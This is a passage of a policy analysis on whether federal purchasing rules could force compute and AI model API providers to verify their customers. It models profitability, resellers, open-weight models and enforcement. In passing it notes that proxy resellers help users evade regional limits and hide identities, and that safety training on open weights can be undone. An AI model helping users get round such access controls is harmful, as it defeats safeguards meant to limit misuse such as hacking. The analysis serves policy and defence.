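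This result depends heavily on the assumption that checks cost 1% of all sales, which is high for a rule that covers only very large customers. The hypothetical check described earlier cost 0.04% of a large training run. The table shows the largest loss of other sales a provider could accept before refusing became more profitable, for running costs of 1% and 0.1%.

| Covered share | Checks cost 1% of sales | Checks cost 0.1% of sales |
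|---|---|---|
| 2% | Complying never pays | 1.5% |
| 3% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% |

When checks are cheap, a provider complies if it sells more to the government than it would lose in sales to other customers. The best objection is that a few enormous customers buy much of the AI compute, so losing even one could cost the provider more than the federal business is worth. But the biggest customers are mostly well-known companies that would pass a check easily. Egan and Heim add that the provider may already investigate customers this large to make sure they can pay.

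Federal business may therefore be enough to get Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to comply, if the checks are cheap and drive few customers away. All four sell to the Pentagon through the same large contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, but their orders under it suggest that the government's leverage is modest. By early 2025 those orders totaled about $2 billion, according to TBR, which is less than 2% of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned from the cloud in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A processor-rental firm with few federal customers, or a Chinese cloud company with none, would have little reason to comply.

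### Government regions and the provider's other customers

Large providers already run separate clouds for the government. The US Army moved a personnel and business system to Oracle's Government Cloud, and Google offers a version of its cloud that is "air-gapped", or isolated from outside networks. After Google's version gained a high-level security accreditation, all four of the Pentagon's cloud vendors could deliver at the highest security levels, according to TBR.

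These clouds make a split offering very easy, because the provider has already paid to separate its government customers. If the rule covered only federal workloads, the provider in the example could earn 39.87 minus D, the extra cost of splitting. Checking everyone would earn it at most 38.9, so it would do that only if D exceeded about 0.97. D should be close to zero because the separate cloud is already running.

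The rule therefore needs an entity-wide condition, which is the part most open to objection. A provider could reasonably ask why an agency that rents servers in Virginia should decide how the provider treats a film studio in Mumbai. If the executive branch imposed the condition alone, a court might rule that the checks had too little to do with the government's purchase. Congress could remove much of this risk by writing the condition into a statute, as it did with Section 889.

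The usage limit also makes the condition less intrusive, because the film studio would rarely rent enough processors to train a frontier model. But the condition would have to cover the provider's affiliates and resellers, wherever their data centres are. Section 889 leaves a gap for corporate groups, and if the condition did the same, a provider could put its government cloud in a separate subsidiary and certify that the subsidiary checks all its customers, who would all be government agencies.

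### Whether anyone could check compliance

Egan and Heim themselves ask how a regulator would find out that a provider had not run the checks properly, since the provider would know far more about its business and technology than the government would. Some providers also sell "confidential compute", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data.

An assessor could verify a good deal without seeing that data, by using billing records to list every customer above the limit and then looking for a verification file on each. A missing file would be a clear breach. A shortage of assessors is also less likely than in defence cybersecurity, because only 21 companies worldwide have about 1% or more of the cloud infrastructure market, though smaller ones that rent out many AI processors would need assessing too.

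It is harder to tell whether the provider did the checks well, because a customer's file can be complete and still name the wrong owner. The government could send test customers with false documents, as researchers have done with DNA companies and firms that set up shell companies. Testers would not have to rent thousands of processors, since they could withdraw once the provider approved the account.

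Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations. Under a purchasing rule, the False Claims Act would provide such rewards without a new law. A low covered share also limits what the provider can gain by lying. In the example, a provider that would otherwise refuse gains only the 1.2 it earns on federal sales, so an expected penalty above 1.2 would deter it. If a court treated the full federal revenue of 3 as the government's loss, triple damages would be 9, and a 14% chance of detection would make cheating unprofitable. But the provider would argue that the agency received working servers and lost nothing, and a court might accept a much smaller estimate of the loss.

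This premise is more plausible than it was for defence cybersecurity, provided the government gets the right to inspect providers' records about their private customers. If providers only attested to their own compliance, the government would have to rely on whistleblowers to learn of violations.

### Where a rejected customer could go

A customer who fails a check at Amazon can try a provider that does no federal business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of the market, which leaves plenty of capacity elsewhere. A company with 1% of the market takes in about $1.7 billion a quarter. A $50 million training run would be about 3% of that, so even a fairly small provider of AI processors could serve the customer.

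New providers can also grow quickly. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. If large providers turned customers away, a competitor could build a business by accepting them. Any American scheme could push some customers abroad, but a purchasing rule would also leave them alternatives inside the United States, because providers could avoid the rule by giving up federal sales.

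Compute suppliers are still harder to replace than DNA suppliers. Someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one careless supplier to mail a small parcel. To train a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of advanced chips with fast connections between them, and Egan and Heim note that chips are so scarce that customers have to request them in advance. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by US technology companies. Only a minority of these data centres contain the necessary chips. Export controls also restrict what Chinese cloud providers can offer.

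A rejected customer might face a delay, a higher price or worse hardware. That could matter a lot for the largest training runs, where a few months may decide who is ahead. For smaller runs, the alternatives are already good enough. The rule could also concentrate the most worrying customers at the providers that check least, where the government has no contracts and does not see who is buying.

### Whether the government would leave

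An agency that dropped Microsoft or Amazon would have to move its data and rebuild systems, with fewer approved vendors to choose from. In GAO's interviews, 15 of 24 agencies already reported trouble obtaining authorised cloud services, and 11 reported technical problems, such as difficulty making different vendors' systems work together. A 2025 executive order also told agencies to buy commercially available services as far as they can, which is in tension with demanding that a provider change how it runs its whole business.

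Providers know this and have seen the Pentagon suspend its own cybersecurity assessments when suppliers struggled, so they would probably expect waivers. Waivers quickly remove the incentive to comply when the covered share is small. In the example with a running cost of 1%, refusing becomes more profitable than complying once a provider that refuses can keep just over 8% of its federal sales, even if complying would drive nobody away. If the checks cost 0.1%, the figure rises to about 83%, which is another reason to keep them cheap.

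The government could, however, apply the rule only to new orders and renewals, so that a provider that refused would lose its federal business gradually. The Pentagon also has four vendors on its main cloud contract and could shift work towards those that comply. The four could defeat the rule if they all refused, but agreeing to do so would risk breaking antitrust law, and each would be tempted to comply and take the others' business.

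The dispute with Anthropic is some evidence that officials will give up a supplier they find useful. But the Pentagon was trying to remove restrictions rather than add them, and it found a replacement almost immediately. An AI model is also usually easier to replace than the cloud that holds an agency's records.

For AI, the threat depends mostly on the Pentagon, which accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%, of the potential value of federal AI contracts in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*. Potential value is the most the contracts could be worth, not what the government has spent. If the Pentagon obtained an exemption on grounds of military need, providers would have little federal AI business left to lose. A March 2025 order that centralised much federal purchasing at GSA should make it easier to apply one rule across civilian agencies, but these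 agencies buy much less AI.

### Adding more covered buyers

The covered share would rise if the rule counted the compute that contractors rent for their private business, as the second part of Section 889 does for equipment. The government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026). The recipients include many large companies whose cloud bills do not appear in estimates of federal cloud spending. Nobody seems to have measured how much compute these companies rent. But if their rentals raised a provider's covered share to 20%, the provider would comply even if it expected to lose about a fifth of its other sales.

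Extending the rules to grantees would add universities and research institutes, which need compute but probably cannot spend as much as large companies. Banks spend more, but the terms their supervisors have obtained from cloud providers protect the banks themselves. A supervisor would find it harder to explain why a bank should care who else trains models in the same data centre.

Large AI developers are the most promising addition because few agencies rent as many processors. A developer that sells its models to the government is already a contractor. If the rule covered all the compute it rents, a processor-rental firm that had never dealt with an agency would have to check its customers or lose the developer's business. If such developers provided half of the firm's revenue and the other inputs were unchanged, the firm would comply unless it expected to lose about 97% of its remaining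 sales by complying.

Some developers might give up their federal contracts if the rule made compute scarcer or more expensive. More of them could also move to their own data centres. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX/xAI now appear in Synergy's rankings as cloud providers, so the same company may be both a covered buyer and an upstream supplier. But an established developer has less to fear from the checks than a new rival with unfamiliar investors, and might even welcome a rule that slows the rival down. Officials would therefore need to set time limits for checks and let rejected customers appeal.

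### A law addressed to the providers

Congress could instead require every compute provider in the United States to verify its large customers. The table compares such a law with an agency rule for federal workloads and an entity-wide condition that Congress writes into purchasing law.

| | Agency rule for federal workloads | Entity-wide condition in statute | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom providers check | Covered buyers | All large customers, if the provider keeps its covered business | All large customers |
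| Speed | Months | Congress has to act | Congress has to act, and Commerce may then need to write rules |
| Durability | Until officials change it | Until Congress changes it, though officials may grant waivers | Until Congress changes it, though enforcement may vary |
| How a provider can avoid the checks | Use a separate government cloud | Give up covered buyers | Move the business out of US jurisdiction |

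Purchasing rules are usually attractive because they are fast. GSA's clause on language models went from first draft to binding term in just over seven months. But only the version for federal workloads is likely to be that quick and legally safe, and it checks the wrong customers. An effective version probably needs Congress, which could instead pass a law requiring the checks directly. Lawmakers might still find it easier to agree on a condition on federal spending than on a new regulatory regime, especially if providers oppose the regime.

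Direct regulation can be slow too. The Commerce Department still hasn't finished the customer identification rules that President Trump ordered almost six years ago. Once finished, the rules would cover providers with no federal customers and would not depend on a threat to withhold federal purchases, though they focus on foreign customers.

A purchasing rule that rests on executive policy is also as easy to undo as the 2024 DNA framework was. Even while it lasts, its effect is limited. NTI concludes that the new DNA policy can narrow the gap between careful and careless suppliers but not close it. The gap would be wider for compute, because the government buys a much smaller share of what compute suppliers sell.

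Agencies could still use purchasing to prepare for a law. They could ask bidders how they verify their largest customers and give credit for good procedures. This would cost little and would not require anyone to give up a deal. Officials would learn how much the checks cost and how many customers they drive away, the two numbers that most affect the model's result. Providers that had already built the checks might then support a law, as DNA manufacturers have. Microsoft called for customer checks in AI before Egan and Heim published their proposal.

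Egan and Heim suggest combining light identity checks for all cloud customers, under the authority of the 2021 order, with thorough checks for customers above the compute threshold. They note that the United States could ultimately press foreign providers to take part by threatening to withhold advanced chips. This threat would be stronger than the threat of losing federal customers, because a cloud company can manage without a few percent of its sales much more easily than without chips.

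## Whether purchasing rules could enforce customer checks by model API providers

A compute provider can identify the customers worth checking by how much they spend, because training a frontier model costs millions of dollars, but misusing a finished model may cost very little. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that customer checks on training usually concern large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Requests to a model are small, numerous and often generated by software. The developer may also have no dealings with the person behind a request, because one company can train a model, another serve it and a third build it into a product.

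Two of the five premises that a compute rule depends on are much harder to satisfy for model APIs. The rule would have to cover customers whom the developer cannot see, and customers who fail a check have better alternatives than those refused compute.

### Four routes to a model

| Route | Who can identify the end user | What the developer sees | What a contract term could require |
|---|---|---|---|
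| Direct account | The developer | The account and its requests | Checks by the developer |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company, at least as far as the account holder | Often nothing, unless the cloud company shares data | Checks by the cloud company, and data sharing for risky models |
| Reseller or routing service | The reseller, if it asks | The reseller's account, with many customers' requests mixed together | Checks by the reseller, and the same terms for anyone it resells to |
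| Another firm's product | The firm that sells the product | The firm's account | Records of users, which the firm discloses after serious misuse |

Developers already check some of their direct customers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users of certain capabilities may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, a process that typically takes less than five minutes. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address and tax identifier. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon can all trace requests to an account, but distinguished this from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

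Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to several developers' models through its marketplace, Bedrock. AWS says the models run in accounts that the developers cannot enter, so data from Anthropic's earlier Claude models stayed with AWS. Anthropic changed this for its most capable models, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Customers must now let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and may have staff review them. AWS blocks requests to these models until the customer agrees. This is good evidence that a developer can attach a condition to a risky model and have another company enforce it. However, the condition does not identify the end user, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for what its own users enter.

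Resellers buy access to models and sell it on, while routing services pass each request to one of many models. Some contracts already extend to a reseller's customers. In Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, "use of" an advanced model means "resale and/or supply" if the customer is a reseller. The routing service OpenRouter requires its customers to promise not to let their own users bypass its limits on restricted models. Until May 2026, a misprint made the promise say that customers "will now allow" this, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The error suggests that few customers had read the promise closely.

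Some resellers also operate without developers' authorisation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market that sells discounted access without regional restrictions, in breach of developers' terms. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that such services spread requests across many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to spot. So customers have used resellers to get round regional limits, and could also use them to hide their identities. There is little evidence on how much traffic goes through these resellers.

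A firm that builds a model into its own product or systems may know its users very well. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway at a financial company where each employee or application logs in with an internal credential. The gateway then adds the developer's credential and records who made the request. The company could tell an investigator which employee was responsible, but the developer would see only the company's account.

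Longer chains are common. Tata Consultancy Services plans to build products based on Claude for clients in health care and finance. A patient who asks a hospital's chatbot a question could therefore be three contracts away from Anthropic.

A developer may know little about its users, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone. It could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. With more warning, Anthropic might have managed nationality checks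 on its direct accounts, but it would have needed help from cloud companies, resellers and employers to check everyone else.

### A contractor that buys through a reseller

Suppose a contractor sells an agency a tool that summarises inspection reports, and buys the model access from a reseller. The reseller sells $20 million of access a year and keeps 10% of that. Covered buyers account for 5% of its sales. Another 30% comes from anonymous accounts, which the reseller knows only by an email address and a prepaid balance.

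The effect on those accounts depends on what the government requires of the contractor:

| Rule for the contractor | Change at the reseller | Change at the developer | What anonymous customers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current GSA clause | It protects the agency's data | It protects the agency's data | Carry on as before |
| Buy through a channel that admits only verified customers | It opens a separate channel | None | Use the ordinary channel |
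| Buy only from resellers that verify everyone | It verifies everyone or drops the contractor | None | Show identification or change reseller |
| Buy only models whose developer makes every reseller verify customers | It verifies everyone or loses the model | It changes its terms for all resellers or gives up covered buyers | Use an unauthorised reseller or an open-weight model |

GSA's clause doesn't cover the anonymous accounts, and it may not cover the reseller either. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a distributor counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. A routing service that passes on the agency's reports would qualify, but a reseller that only sends bills might not.

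If the government asked for a verified channel, the reseller could easily set up a separate address for verified customers and keep selling the same models anonymously through its usual one. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* describes something similar, with separate addresses for customers who want their requests processed in the United States or the EU. A customer can have OpenRouter reject any request that arrives at another address.

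A rule that required the reseller to verify all its customers would prevent this, but the reseller might not accept it. The reseller earns a yearly margin of $100,000 from covered buyers and $600,000 from anonymous accounts. If checks drove away more than a sixth of the anonymous business, the reseller would earn more by dropping the contractor, even if the checks were free. The contractor would then find another reseller, and the anonymous accounts would stay with the original one.

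Neither of these rules affects the developer. It could truthfully state that it had verified its customer, because its customer is the reseller. The rule therefore has to make the developer require every reseller it supplies to check its own customers. That duty passes down the distribution chain towards the end user, like the one Commerce proposed for foreign resellers of compute. A developer has far more power over a reseller than the contractor does, because it can cut off the reseller's access to the model. Its terms would also cover resellers that have no government customers.

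The rule affects only sales covered by the developer's contracts. An unauthorised reseller either has no agreement with the developer or has already broken it. An authorised reseller may also offer open-weight models, which it can keep selling to anonymous customers because no developer can cut it off.

The contractor would also have to vouch for checks that it cannot observe. Baker Botts made a similar objection to GSA's March draft, pointing out that a whistleblower would sue the company that held the contract rather than the one that controlled the technology. The contractor would have much more to fear from the False Claims Act than the reseller would, unless the reseller had knowingly given the contractor a false statement.

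### What government business is worth to a developer

The small number of suppliers helps the government. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models. Officials could negotiate with all four, whereas there are too many defence contractors or DNA companies to do the same. Nearly all the leading developers want government and enterprise customers. Some already verify users of sensitive capabilities, so for those developers the rule would extend an existing practice.

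Government revenue looks small compared with the rest of model API providers' business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. The Pentagon agreement it lost was worth up to $200 million, which would have been about 0.3% of that revenue even if Anthropic had earned it all in one year.

With a covered share that low, the developer has little reason under the earlier model to check every customer. Even if the checks cost nothing, refusing would be more profitable once the checks drove away about 0.3% of other sales. Checks on only the riskiest capabilities are easier to accept. If those capabilities brought in 5% of sales, the developer could lose about 6% of that business before refusing became more profitable.

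The true covered share is higher because other agencies and contractors also buy Claude. Anthropic's estimate of its losses from the Pentagon dispute suggests the share would be higher still if the rule counted contractors' private use. Anthropic risked that business to keep its limits on military use, but developers have less reason to resist customer checks that help them enforce their own rules.

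Providers could still object to the number of people they would have to check. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". At an assumed $1 per check, verifying 200 million people would cost $200 million, equal to the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A rule for API accounts would cover far fewer people, since many use the model through an app or another firm's product. But a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, with questions about ownership and purpose, would cost much more than $1.

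Lost customers may matter more to providers than the cost of the checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that users may switch to developers that do not ask for identification, or run their own models. Companies with enterprise contracts are unlikely to leave over this, because the developer already knows who they are, but individuals may mind more. BlueDot Impact points out that some people talk to AI as they would to a therapist or a close friend, so linking their identities to their conversations could expose very private information.

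The government could get faster results by giving the developer a direct order. Commerce's June order took only hours to change what Anthropic's customers could use. However, Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated API access to a model as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. A purchasing rule backed by a statute would be slower but might have a firmer legal basis.

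### Models that need no account

A customer who fails a developer's check can use an open-weight model instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that releasing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor or ban users. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, because people who have the weights can often undo the training.

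The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

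The gap between open and closed models seems to be somewhat wider for hacking, which is one of the main reasons to check customers. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar figure in October with a newer open model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these comparisons use closed models that the public could already buy, so developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

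A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An identity check on a better model would not have stopped someone from doing this.

Customer checks on closed models therefore delay unchecked access to a given capability, probably by three to seven months. AISI regards this gap, when only closed models have the newest abilities, as a chance for defenders to prepare. Those months can be very useful if software companies use them to fix the weaknesses that a new model finds. The checks might also lengthen the gap by making it harder to copy closed models through fake accounts. It is uncertain how much open models depend on such copying, so a rule-maker should not count on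 this benefit.

A rule could also cover companies that host open-weight models, since they are model API providers too. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rely on a host. But any host can offer the same model, and hosts without government customers have no reason to comply. Users can run smaller models without a host. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the best systems within a year.

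The US government has so far left open models mostly alone. It debated banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. As of August, the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover them either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Checks on every account

Under the broadest design, covered buyers could use only developers that verify every customer on every access route. An assessor could check compliance fairly easily, because any account without an identity record would be a violation.

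This design would repeat the main failure of banking KYC, in which banks spend heavily on checking ordinary customers and catch little crime. Forrester observes that simple, low-risk questions don't need strong proof of identity. A developer might also close accounts in countries whose documents are hard to verify, much as buyers in the Congo found it cheaper to leave the region than to investigate their suppliers. Anthropic's checks already exclude digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so some honest customers will have no acceptable ID.

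The legal link to federal purchasing would also be weak for an account that a student uses for help with an essay.

### Checks only for high-risk capabilities

A narrower rule would require full checks only for customers who want abilities such as advanced hacking or help with dangerous biology, so most accounts would be unaffected. This fits what developers already do, and Amazon's data-sharing condition for Fable 5 suggests that a marketplace could enforce checks for particular models.

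The difficulty is deciding which capabilities count as high risk. Developers who decide for themselves have a reason to define the term narrowly, much as defence contractors had a reason to score themselves highly. "Legitimate need" is also as open to interpretation for hacking tools as for dangerous DNA sequences. NIST could reduce both problems by publishing the high-risk categories and sending providers test customers with false stories.

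Customers could also split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and send them to several developers, as Esvelt fears could happen with DNA orders. Each developer might then see no reason for a full check. To find the pattern, developers would have to share information about suspicious customers, which raises the same privacy and antitrust problems that compute providers would face.

Assessors would need records of how the developer handled risky requests, but developers may not keep these for long. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some approved customers opt out of storage. Google keeps some of its logs for 60 or 90 days. A yearly assessment would therefore miss most of the year's requests. A DNA supplier has to keep its records for eight years. The rule could require developers to keep the identity file and the reason for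 each approval for years, while deleting ordinary conversations on the usual schedule.

### Certified resellers

Under a third design, covered buyers could use only certified resellers. To be certified, a reseller would have to verify its customers and refuse to supply uncertified resellers. A reseller is a convenient place to check because many customers' requests pass through it, much as ore from many mines passes through a smelter.

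Certification could also protect the government's own purchases. *KBF* (2026) tested whether sellers supply the model they advertise by asking questions at the edge of a model's factual knowledge and comparing the answers with those of the genuine model. In an audit of unofficial resellers, 7 of 28 services did not match the model they advertised. An assessor could run this test without the reseller's cooperation. An agency has an obvious interest in getting the model it paid for, so this part of the certificate would be easy to defend in court. But the test would not show whether the reseller checks its other customers.

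Certification could go wrong in the same way as the Congolese tagging scheme, in which minerals from unapproved mines entered the supply chain with approved tags. An uncertified reseller could open an account with a certified one and pass its own customers' requests through that account. Assessors would have to look for accounts whose traffic seemed to come from many unrelated people. Resellers with few covered customers might also leave the scheme, as some smelters did. If hundreds of small resellers applied, there could be too few assessors, as there were for the Pentagon.

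Combining certification with checks for high-risk capabilities would avoid some of these problems. The rule would limit covered buyers to developers that verify customers for their riskiest models and supply those models only to certified resellers. Resellers that sold only ordinary models would need no certificate, so fewer companies would have to be assessed. Developers would enforce the rule against resellers with no government business, which no contractor could do. Because the rule would still be an entity-wide condition, Congress should write it into law.

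The list of risky capabilities would need frequent revision because open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Once anyone can download a model that is equally good at a task, checking the closed model's customers inconveniences honest ones and stops few others. BlueDot Impact also treats customer checks as a measure for use while society adapts to a new capability. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, a list that officials revise once a year would usually be out of date.
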